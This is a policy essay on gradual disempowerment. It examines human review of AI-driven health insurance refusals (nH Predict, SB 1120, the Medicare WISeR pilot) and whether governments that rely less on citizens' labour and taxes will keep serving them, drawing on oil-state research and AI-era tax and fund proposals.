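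The hypothesis is that insurers let software choose which care to question because it saves money and their rivals do it too. A clinician still signs each refusal, but signs so many that the review becomes a formality. Some patients then lose care they need without anyone seriously considering their case. Any part of this could be false. For instance, clinicians might check refusals carefully, or most of the refused care might be useless.

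### What is documented and what is alleged

The best-known case concerns Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65. More than half of its members have chosen a private Medicare Advantage plan instead of traditional Medicare. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each of these members, so the insurer keeps what it doesn't spend on care. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages members' nursing and rehabilitation after they leave hospital. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients.

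Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Lokken's estate and other patients sued in November 2023. They allege that the nH Predict algorithm replaced doctors' judgement, that staff had to follow it or risk losing their jobs, and that over 90% of appealed refusals were overturned. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) let part of the case proceed, but the ruling is not evidence for the allegations because the judge had to assume at that stage that they were true.

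UnitedHealth Group gives a different account. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, who examines the patient's records and decides. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) quotes a 2023 company statement that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and only helps families and caregivers plan.

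Both accounts could be largely true. A doctor could sign every refusal while nH Predict influences which cases reach the doctor and what length of stay looks normal. There are about 16 coordinators for every doctor, so a lot depends on how the coordinators choose which cases to refer. Potter reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the software projected. That target gives coordinators a reason to refer any patient who stays longer.

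More evidence may come out. In March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how much it expected to save, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code.

The strongest official finding is that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled, from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. It appears in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The figures came from the company's own documents, but they don't isolate the software's effect. naviHealth also brought new staff and procedures, and insurers had relaxed some approval rules early in the pandemic, which may have made the 2020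 rate unusually low.

The complaint against Cigna is that its doctors reviewed claims too quickly. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents, that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx had flagged claims where the test didn't match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool with no AI in it, and that it denies nobody care because it checks claims after treatment. Patients can still be left with the bill for that treatment, though. If Cigna is right that PxDx isn't AI, review can become nominal without AI, so a remedy aimed only at AI might miss the problem.

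### Who could change a decision

| Actor | Power | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| State insurance regulators | Inspect the records of insurers they license, and fine them | They can't set coverage rules for Medicare Advantage |
| Medicare's administrator | Write the rules for Medicare Advantage and audit the insurers | He is also under pressure to cut spending |
| Congress | Change the law or cut off a programme's money | The parties disagree |
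| Courts | Force insurers to produce documents and pay damages | A case can take years |
| Employers who buy cover | Choose the insurer and negotiate the contract | Many pay the claims themselves, so refusals save them money |
| Doctors | Appeal, or supply missing records | Nobody pays them for the time |
| Patients | Appeal or sue | They are ill, and few try |

Some employers may want insurers to refuse more claims. *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) reports that six large employers are suing the company for improperly approving claims that the employers had to pay. A planner might otherwise count on employers to demand fewer refusals, because they want healthy staff and could take their business elsewhere.

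Doctors have a better reason to help but little time. The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny* cites an American Medical Association survey in which doctors reported completing an average of 40 prior authorization requests each per week. Their professional associations can do what individual doctors can't, and one of them was behind the law that starts the chain below.

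### From SB 1120 to a patient

California passed SB 1120 in September 2024, and it took effect the following January. Under the law, only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may decide that care is medically unnecessary, as DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024) explains. Software may assist with that decision. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024) names the California Medical Association as the bill's sponsor and records a 37–0 vote in the state Senate.

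SB 1120 would probably not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California. Federal law overrides nearly all state rules on Medicare Advantage, which is why the Minnesota judge dismissed most of the patients' claims. Another federal law generally stops states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves. SB 1120 therefore mainly covers people whose insurer holds a California licence and bears the cost of their care.

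The claims that survived in Minnesota were for breach of contract, because UnitedHealth's own documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Such claims are useful where state law can't apply, though an insurer could prevent them by rewording next year's documents. Medicare has a similar rule. Guidance from February 2024 lets Medicare Advantage insurers use AI as long as human professionals are involved in judging medical necessity, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2024), which calls the California law "both prescriptive and vague."

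For the people SB 1120 does cover, the chain runs as follows.

| Who acts and how | Why they would | Evidence so far | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| State regulators check how insurers make refusals | The law gives them the job, and patients complain | They can audit the software and penalise wilful violations | They read the insurer's written policy instead of its cases |
| The insurer gives a clinician authority and enough time | It wants to avoid fines and lawsuits | UnitedHealth describes trained doctors; Cigna's reportedly took 1.2 seconds | The clinician signs in bulk |
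| The clinician spots a wrong recommendation and overrules it | Professional duty | Experiments show that people catch some errors and miss many | She trusts the software, or has a target to meet |
| The insurer approves the care, and the doctor provides it | The doctor thinks the patient needs it | Hospitals in a federal pilot report long waits | Approval comes too late, or the doctor never asked |

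The law is the only finished link. Each later link weakens the law's effect, as with human oversight under the EU AI Act. The third row matters most because the law contributes nothing if the clinician always agrees with the software.

### Whether the reviewer will correct the AI

In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that requiring human oversight makes faulty software look acceptable. Much of his evidence came from older tools such as risk scores, but experiments since then have tested people working with newer AI.

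In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to check an AI's answers. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the rest, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, their scores on those fell by about 28 points. Trained doctors with time to think therefore resisted much of the bad advice, but not all of it.

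People may do worse when no answer is clearly right. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job applicants, with or without help from a simulated AI. Working alone or with a neutral AI, they chose applicants of different races equally often. When the AI strongly favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. Whether an elderly man needs a fourth week of rehabilitation often has no clearly right answer either.

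Reviewers may also let an AI's mistakes stand because correcting them takes effort. In a randomized experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions, and those who had to correct errors as well as flag them let more errors through. This suggests looking at which decision takes an insurer's staff more work. According to UnitedHealth, one coordinator can approve care, but refusing it also requires a doctor, which should favour patients. A target based on the software's projection would push the other way, because a coordinator who approves a longer stay might have to answer for it. The pay and discipline records that the court ordered could show which pressure was stronger.

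None of these experiments used insurers' own clinicians, and nobody appears to have published one that did. A reviewer who handles similar cases every day might get better at spotting errors, or might just agree faster. The doctors in Pakistan also faced errors in half their cases, and people probably check less carefully when errors are rarer. Together, the experiments give reason to expect a reviewer to correct some wrong refusals, but not to rely on her to correct most.

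An insurer or regulator could test SB 1120's assumption that reviewers will overrule the software when it is wrong. It could take old cases in which outside doctors had overturned a refusal, remove the names, and mix them into reviewers' ordinary work with the software's original recommendation attached. The share of these recommendations that reviewers overrule would show how often they catch such errors. To separate the software's influence from the difficulty of the cases, the insurer or regulator could hide the recommendation from a randomly chosen half of the reviewers.

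### Medicare's own pilot

The federal government is extending this kind of review to traditional Medicare, where doctors had rarely needed approval. According to Potter, traditional Medicare had fewer than 400,000 prior authorizations in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there now need approval for more than a dozen kinds of procedure, including steroid injections for back pain. CMS hired private companies to review the requests and encouraged them to use AI, but a clinician must review every refusal.

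There is a real case for doing this. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS cited an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is waste. Unnecessary procedures also put patients at risk.

The pilot also complicates the diagnosis, because traditional Medicare is delegating decisions too, even though it has no shareholders and isn't trying to undercut anyone. The wish to save money may therefore be enough to drive delegation, even without competitors. If so, much of the pressure to delegate would remain even if insurers agreed to hold back.

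CMS pays the companies a share of the savings from requests that don't lead to a paid claim, and nothing for a refusal that a patient overturns on appeal. It also cuts the payment if a company's decisions are slow or inaccurate, but only by 5–10%, according to records that EFF, a digital-rights group, sued to obtain. A company that lost the full 10% could recover the money by refusing about 11% more requests (1 / 0.9 = 1.11), as long as patients didn't overturn the extra refusals.

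Patients and doctors will seldom file a formal appeal, because they can do so only if the doctor goes ahead with the procedure and submits a claim (DLA Piper, 2026), so someone has to risk not being paid. The clinician who is supposed to correct the AI works for a company that earns more when she doesn't, and none of the experiments reproduced that incentive.

Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes the best study so far. Researchers used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients there got 15% fewer of the back injections than expected, and nearly 20% fewer of the other procedures. The gap narrowed after the first three months. The researchers can't yet say how much of the missing care was necessary.

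The study also doesn't show what the AI did. Some doctors may have stopped requesting approval, and some patients were still waiting. In February, CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, though the limit was three days. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two weeks. A hospital association ran that survey and a senator who opposes the pilot published it, but the government's own letters also describe serious delays.

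Ohio might help separate these explanations. Its contractor, Innovaccer, had not finished its software in time and told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. If the number of procedures fell as much in Ohio as elsewhere during those weeks, paperwork probably mattered more than refusals. The company's online portal was also late, which would complicate the comparison.

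### Requiring review or measuring results

A review requirement specifies who must make a decision. Regulators can also look at how the decisions turn out, but most available measures are easy to misread.

| Measure | How it could look good when decisions are bad |
|---|---|
| A clinician signed every refusal | Clinicians sign without reading |
| Few requests refused | Doctors have stopped asking for care they expect the insurer to refuse |
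| Few refusals overturned | Appealing is too hard |
| Plenty of time spent on each case | Reviewers leave files open on screen |
| Outside doctors agree with a random sample of refusals | The file omits facts that would have helped the patient |

Reversal rates cause the most confusion. The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the share of appealed refusals that patients won. Potter reports that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, patients would have appealed about two of every 1,000 refusals, and nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some win only because their doctor sends a missing document.

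Figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers have the same gap. In 2023 these insurers refused 3.2 million requests. Patients or doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals. If every successful appeal meant a wrong refusal, at least 9.6% of refusals were wrong (0.12 × 0.8). If every unappealed refusal was also wrong, the share could be as high as 97.6%, which leaves a range too wide for a regulator to do much with.

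Since the start of 2026, federal rules have required many insurers to give a specific reason for each refusal and to publish how often they approve requests, refuse them and reverse their decisions. But insurers may combine all services into one figure, so a sharp rise in refused nursing care could be hidden among millions of routine approvals. Solum's *AI Prior Authorization in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, therefore seems too hopeful in expecting the rules to let people compare insurers on the same procedure. The Senate staff had asked for figures on each type of service and for audits whenever refusals jumped, according to AJMC's *Insurers AI Denials of Postacute Care Face Senate Scrutiny*.

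If outside doctors re-examined 400 of an insurer's refusals, chosen at random, they could estimate the share that was wrong to within about 5 percentage points. Appeals can't provide this estimate because they leave out patients who gave up, but a random sample would include them.

Penalties then need to reflect all the wrong refusals, not just those in the sample. Suppose a wrong refusal saves an insurer $10,000 and auditors examine one refusal in 100. If they fined only the wrong refusals they found, they would have to charge $1 million for each to remove the profit. It would be easier to make the insurer reopen every similar refusal from that year. When Medicare's auditors find overpayments in a sample of a doctor's claims, they already demand repayment of the estimated total.

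The review requirement is still useful even with outcome measures, because without it an insurer could refuse care with no clinician to question and no record of anyone's reasons. But a regulator that can check only one thing should check whether refusals were right rather than who signed them.

### Who should act first

Medicare's administrator could help the most people, but he oversees the WISeR pilot and wants it to save money. Congress has a chance to act now. The Senate voted 50–46 in July against taking up a repeal of WISeR, but a House committee had approved a ban on funding it. The temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January. A group could ask for random audits of refusals as a condition of any further funding, but it has probably missed this funding vote if its wording isn't finished.

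The best place to start is California's Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates most of the plans that SB 1120 covers. It already inspects each plan at least once every three years. It also runs a scheme in which outside doctors review refusals that patients appeal, and the insurer has to obey their decision. Sending these doctors some refusals that nobody appealed would extend an existing routine instead of starting a new one. The addressee is the official in charge of the inspections, and the sentence might read:

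*If outside doctors find that more than 10% of an insurer's refusals were wrong, the head of inspections, who can demand its records and would otherwise check mainly its written policies, will require it to reopen that year's similar refusals by December 2027.*

The California Medical Association is a good partner because it sponsored the law and its members handle the refusals. But it has an interest in insurers paying for more treatment, so it should not choose the outside doctors. The department would also need its lawyers to confirm that it may use the scheme for patients who never appealed.

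A one-year plan could have these dates and signs of failure:

| By | What should have happened | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2027 | The department agrees to test two large insurers | It offers only to review their policies |
| End of June | Each insurer supplies a list of refusals, the time spent on each and the software's recommendation | It says it keeps no such records |
| End of September | Outside doctors have judged 400 refusals from each, without seeing the recommendation | They disagree with one another too often to say which refusals were wrong |
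| December | The department publishes the results and acts on them | It publishes an average that names no insurer, or finds many wrong refusals and orders nothing |

The results could also show that the diagnosis is wrong. If only 2% of refusals were mistaken, nominal review would be doing little harm at these insurers, and the planner should look elsewhere. If hurried reviewers made no more mistakes than careful ones, giving them more time would not help, and the department should examine the software or the staff's targets. Two insurers can't represent the industry, but their results would make it much harder for the others to refuse the same test.

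### How far the case reaches

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people can keep formal authority after they have lost control, as Britain's King still formally approves taxes but doesn't decide them. A doctor who signs coverage refusals in batches has lost control in much the same way. Health insurance offers a rare chance to measure whether formal authority still affects decisions, by counting how often reviewers overrule the software and how often they should have.

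But a bad result here would be weak evidence of a general loss of human influence. Insurers had reasons to refuse care long before they used AI, and people still set the software's goals. Patients also have lawyers, senators and the medical profession on their side, while people whose savings or careers depend on AI decisions elsewhere may have no organised support.

A good result would not settle the wider question either, because these decisions are unusually easy to check. Each one concerns a single named person, and other doctors can later judge whether it was wrong. The same audit could work for benefit claims or loan applications, but not for a company whose directors let AI choose which products to develop, because no outside panel could review 400 of those choices and say how many were mistakes.

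## A worked map: governments that depend less on their citizens' work

The second map starts from a diagnosis that is harder to test, the part of gradual disempowerment that concerns the state. If AI replaces citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, the state may have less reason to serve them. This change would probably take decades, without any single decision causing it. Governments are best placed to prevent it, but they might gain from it.

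### The argument link by link

Kulveit and colleagues start with tax. A government that relies on taxes from skilled work benefits when its people are educated and inventive. If most of its revenue came from the profits of AI systems, it would benefit much less from this. Governments today also depend on soldiers and police, and can't treat them or the communities they come from too badly, because they might refuse orders or let others overthrow the government. Autonomous weapons and surveillance would weaken that limit. Officials and judges also use their own judgement when they apply the law, and AI could take over much of that work.

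Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument but worry more about the people who would control AI. On their account, states and companies invest in ordinary people because they profit from it, or because those people could threaten their power. If AI can do the same work for less money, companies stop hiring people. States then get their revenue from a few AI companies and see little return on spending for schools. A state that taxed those companies heavily to support everyone else might fall behind its rivals.

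Drago and Laine accept that institutions have a lot of inertia, but they think incentives outweigh it in the long run. In one of their examples, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated. Iron later armed whole infantries, and power spread. But a few cases chosen to fit a theory can't show how often incentives outweigh inertia, or how long that takes.

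| Link | Why it might hold | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI does much of the paid work | It costs less | People find new work, or customers prefer humans |
| 2. Revenue moves from wages to AI profits | Taxes follow the money | Citizens own the AI companies and pay tax on the income |
| 3. The state gains less from investing in people | Educated workers no longer bring in much tax | Voters want schools and hospitals anyway |
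| 4. AI replaces soldiers, police and officials | Rival states do the same | Laws keep people in those jobs |
| 5. Rulers cut services and rights | It saves money and fewer people can resist | Elections, courts and rival elites |

### What happened in oil states

Both papers rely on an analogy with "rentier states", which fund themselves largely with payments from abroad, usually for oil, instead of by taxing their people. The analogy is useful because political scientists have data on these states.

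Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, ran the best-known test, using 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its oil exports as a share of its economy. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the state's democracy score five years earlier. A rise of one standard deviation in oil exports went with a fall of 0.49 points over five years. A state as reliant on oil as Angola or Kuwait would lose 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not, which fits the theory because farming employs many people and brings governments little direct income.

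The effect was much smaller in richer countries. In Ross's model, a discovery worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income is $800, but by only 0.16 if it is $8,000. Ross noted that large discoveries seemed not to harm democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

In a footnote, he also reported that oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based their 2011 challenge on this kind of comparison. It removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as culture or colonial history, which might explain both the oil dependence and the lack of democracy. With data going back to 1800, they found no sign that oil held democracy back. They judged that at most eight of 53 resource-reliant states might have suffered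 politically from their resources.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was partly right. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries, but after 1980 the other countries did so more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross think the change came from who received the money. Foreign companies had kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms. Ross was defending his own earlier finding, but he used his critics' data and methods, which makes the result more convincing.

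Later work also supports the view that the source of a government's revenue matters. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, built a better revenue dataset and found that oil harms democracy mainly by changing where governments get their revenue. They describe this as a long-term relationship, so we should not expect a new source of revenue to change politics within a few years.

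Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that the pattern is general. They argue that it comes overwhelmingly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They also argue that the smallest of these distort the statistics through survivorship bias, because oil helped them survive as separate countries and so added autocracies to the data without making any country less free. Mexico and Indonesia became democratic despite their oil, and Smith and Waldner think oil may even have helped some new democracies last.

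The evidence therefore moderately supports the claim that oil money in government hands has helped some autocrats stay in power since about 1980. It gives little support to the claim that such money destroys established democracies.

Autocrats who don't need taxes may still look after their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) asserts that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is badly wrong about Oman. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog in which child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had about as much resource income per person, but infant deaths there were still 109 per 1,000. To explain the difference, Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. AI policing could remove that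 threat, so future autocrats may have less reason to provide welfare.

### What the analogy leaves out

Most oil autocracies did not have strong elections or courts before they found oil. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and its courts, press and civil service worked well. Citizens of rich democracies would likewise enter an AI economy with votes and legal rights. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

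Ownership also differs. Private companies own most advanced AI, so its ownership is more like that of the oil industry before 1970 than after. *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, a survey of this research, cites work in which the effect of oil depends on whether it is publicly or privately owned. But a government that heavily taxed AI profits might end up in much the same position as one that owned an oil company.

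In one respect the analogy understates the danger. Oil states still need people to staff their armies, police forces and ministries, while in the fourth link AI replaces those people. No country has ever been able to do without them, so data on oil states can't test this link.

### Pay, revenue and influence

The labour share is the part of what businesses produce that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In the United States, it fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). That is the lowest level since the series began in 1947, down from 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). The Bureau revises its data, so the comparison with 2000 is approximate.

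AI can't explain most of that fall. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the drop came years before companies could use today's AI. AI may have contributed to the recent low, but we can't tell how much from the series alone.

A government's budget can depend on workers just as much after the labour share falls. If the government taxes all pay at 30%, and pay falls from 63.9% to 52.8% of output, its revenue from that tax falls from about 19% of output to 16%. It could raise the rate to about 36% and collect the same share of output as before.

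Revenue figures measure more directly how much a government depends on its citizens' work. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes supplied about half of US federal revenue, payroll taxes about a third and corporate taxes about a tenth. Some of the individual income tax falls on dividends and capital gains rather than wages. Drago and Laine put corporate taxes at 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. They compare this with roughly 30% from oil in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Governments of rich countries are still far from getting most of their revenue from AI profits.

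Political influence needs a separate measure, such as how often policy changes when most voters want it to, or whether governments that lose elections leave office. Pay could fall for decades without changing either, and a government could start ignoring its voters while the labour share was rising.

### Taxes for an economy with little paid work

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask how governments could raise money if machines did almost all valuable work. As pay shrinks towards zero as a share of output, so does the most that a tax on it could raise. Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on consumption taxes. In their model, a constant 25% tax on purchases has the same effect as a 20% tax on pay plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth (0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2). The tax on purchases therefore still raises money from the owners of capital when pay is low.

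Later, AI systems might use more and more resources for purposes other than human consumption. Governments would then have to tax AI capital directly. In a simple version of the model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at around 4%.

These taxes could keep a government solvent without giving it any reason to care about people who don't work. Suppose the government gives someone with no other income $1,000, and she spends it all on goods that carry the 25% tax. The government gets $200 back, for a net loss of $800. If the $1,000 had come from shares she owned, the government would have gained $200. A consumption tax therefore preserves some of a citizen's fiscal importance only if she has money that didn't come from the state.

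Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, is fairly hopeful about reform. He points out that governments created the welfare state, the modern income tax and value added taxes in response to major economic shifts, though sometimes late. But all of those governments needed large workforces, and many needed large armies, so their reforms are weak evidence of what a government would do if it needed neither.

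### Who could act

| Actor | What it could decide | Why it might | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry | Which taxes replace those on pay | It needs the revenue | Protecting citizens' influence isn't its job |
| Fiscal council, which independently checks budget plans | Which long-term risks to report | Falling pay would upset its forecasts | It can't change taxes or spending |
| Statistical agency | How to classify revenue | Forecasters ask for the data | Some taxes fall on both pay and capital |
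| Legislature | Whether to create a fund or require a report | Members want to be re-elected | The next legislature can reverse it |
| Constitutional drafters | Which promises need more than an ordinary vote to undo | They may not know who will hold power next | They rarely get the chance |
| OECD | A definition that countries share | Members already compare their taxes | It can't force anyone to act |

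"Governments" would fail the addressee test, but several of these bodies have a routine that someone could extend. Fiscal councils look like the best place to start because they are independent and already publish warnings about the future. Constitutional drafters could offer the strongest protection, but a convention may not happen within a planner's lifetime.

### Reporting how much revenue depends on work

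The first action is to publish an annual figure for the share of government revenue that depends on people's work, including the consumption taxes people pay out of their wages. Suppose a government raises $50 of every $100 from taxes on pay, $30 from taxes on consumption and $20 from taxes on profits. If wages fund two-thirds of consumption, $20 of the consumption tax also depends on work, for a total of $70. Now suppose pay falls by 30% and the state replaces the lost income with payments funded by a tax on AI profits. Taxes on pay then raise $35. Consumption taxes still raise $30, but only $14 of that comes from wages, so the total that depends on work falls to $49. A table that listed revenue only by type of tax would show the $15 fall in taxes on pay but miss the $6 fall in consumption taxes paid out of wages.

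Ireland shows that the early links can hold. Corporate tax more than doubled as a share of its tax revenue in about a decade, and a handful of foreign companies pay much of it. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council repeatedly warned about relying on this money. In 2024 parliament created the Future Ireland Fund to save some of it for later costs such as pensions. Others gave similar warnings, so the fund can't be credited to the council alone.

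| Who acts and how | Why they would | Where the chain could break |
|---|---|---|
| The fiscal council publishes the share | It already forecasts each tax | It decides that the assumptions are too uncertain |
| The finance ministry prepares for a fall | It wants steady revenue | **It switches to taxing AI profits and stops there** |
| Parliament's budget committee asks what will protect people without wages | Opposition members want an issue | Nobody has a proposal ready |
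| Parliament passes a protection | Voters still decide who governs | A later parliament repeals it |

The second row is the most dangerous because the ministry would be doing its job well. It would use the warning to make the budget safe from falling wages, which completes the second link of the diagnosis. The report therefore needs a reader outside the ministry:

*If the share of revenue that depends on work falls by 5 percentage points in five years, the chair of the Irish parliament's budget committee, who can call ministers to give evidence and would otherwise ask mainly about the deficit, will hold a hearing on protected payments within six months.*

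Five points is an arbitrary threshold. It should be low enough to trigger the hearing while most revenue still comes from work.

### A public fund with protected payouts

The second action is a publicly owned fund that invests in AI companies, among others, and pays every adult an equal share of the returns. Korinek and Lockwood see such funds as insurance. The returns probably rise if AI takes over most work, just as tax revenue from wages falls. If AI disappoints, the returns stay modest, but people still have wages.

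A fund would have to be enormous to replace wages. Norway's was worth over $300,000 per person when Drago and Laine wrote, and paying out 3% a year would give each Norwegian about $9,000. The United States would need a fund of about $100 trillion, roughly three times its yearly output, to match that amount per person. A smaller fund might grow quickly in an AI boom, but only if the government buys shares before their prices reflect the expected boom.

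| Who acts and how | Why they would | Where the chain could break |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature buys shares now | It wants insurance against falling wages | Voters prefer tax cuts or services today |
| Independent managers run the fund | The law requires it | Ministers push them to support favoured companies |
| The fund pays every adult equally | The law or constitution guarantees it | **A later government cuts the payments** |
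| People can support themselves and oppose the government | They have income without a wage | They fear losing the payments if they speak out |

Alaska has already tested the third row by paying residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend to help with a budget deficit, and in 2017 the state's supreme court upheld the veto. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised full payments, but the legislature has usually paid less than the old formula would give.

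The fund could also create the problem it was meant to solve, because it would give the government a large income that doesn't come from taxpayers. Both Prichard and colleagues and Andersen and Ross associate such income with less democracy. Korinek and Lockwood also discuss Universal Basic Capital, in which people own the shares themselves. The government would then have to tax its citizens to get any of the returns, and taking millions of private accounts would be more conspicuous than reducing a budget item. Some people would sell their shares early, though, so the law would have to restrict sales.

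### Whether a state can bind itself

Both actions need a government to limit its own future choices while its reason to respect those limits is weakening. Governments still depend on workers but feel little urgency to act, and that dependence may be gone by the time the need is obvious. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* concludes that legislation has to come first, but passing a law early doesn't give a later government a reason to obey it.

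Korinek and Lockwood describe a similar problem with investors. A surprise one-time tax on wealth would be efficient in theory, but they consider it impractical, partly because a government can't credibly promise not to repeat it. Citizens who live on public payments would have the same reason to doubt a government's promises, and unlike investors, they couldn't move their money abroad.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruler would gain 10 by stopping the payments but lose 40 if she were removed from power as a result. She keeps paying as long as the chance of removal is above 25%. Strikes contribute 15 percentage points to that chance, unrest 15 and elections 20, for a total of 50%. If AI makes strikes harmless, the chance falls to 35% and she still pays. If AI policing also prevents unrest, it falls to 20% and she stops. A useful commitment must either raise that chance, for example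 by requiring a referendum before any cut, or reduce what she gains by stopping.

Optimists can reply that elections alone may be enough. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. This is the best everyday evidence against the diagnosis, although pensioners also have working children and a claim based on past contributions. Nobody knows how well a whole population without wages would do, especially when competing for influence with companies that have far more money to spend on politics.

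Rival elites such as landowners, regional governments and smaller companies could also help, because they have reason to fear a ruler who can ignore the courts. But they might defend property rights in general while letting the government cut payments to everyone else. A fund could make such cuts harder by holding the same class of shares as wealthy investors. The government then couldn't devalue the fund's shares without also hurting those investors, who can afford good lawyers.

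Early commitments can last if their wording is strong enough. In Alaska, the constitutional protection of the Permanent Fund's principal has held since 1976, while the dividend, which was set only by ordinary law, has not. But Alaska's government still needed its citizens, so the protection's survival is only modest evidence that a similar commitment would last under a government that didn't.

Drago and Laine doubt that institutions alone would be stable, and want to spread technology that keeps people economically useful. That would address the cause more directly. But Korinek and Lockwood cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which steering technology towards helping workers stops being effective once labour has lost most of its value, so this remedy would also have to start early.

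None of these measures would keep people in the army or the police. A legislature could require human officers to approve any use of force against civilians, and such a law would be easier to pass before the forces had bought the machines. Keeping human soldiers for national defence would be harder, because a country that did so while its rivals automated might lose a war. It would need those rivals to hold back from automating too.
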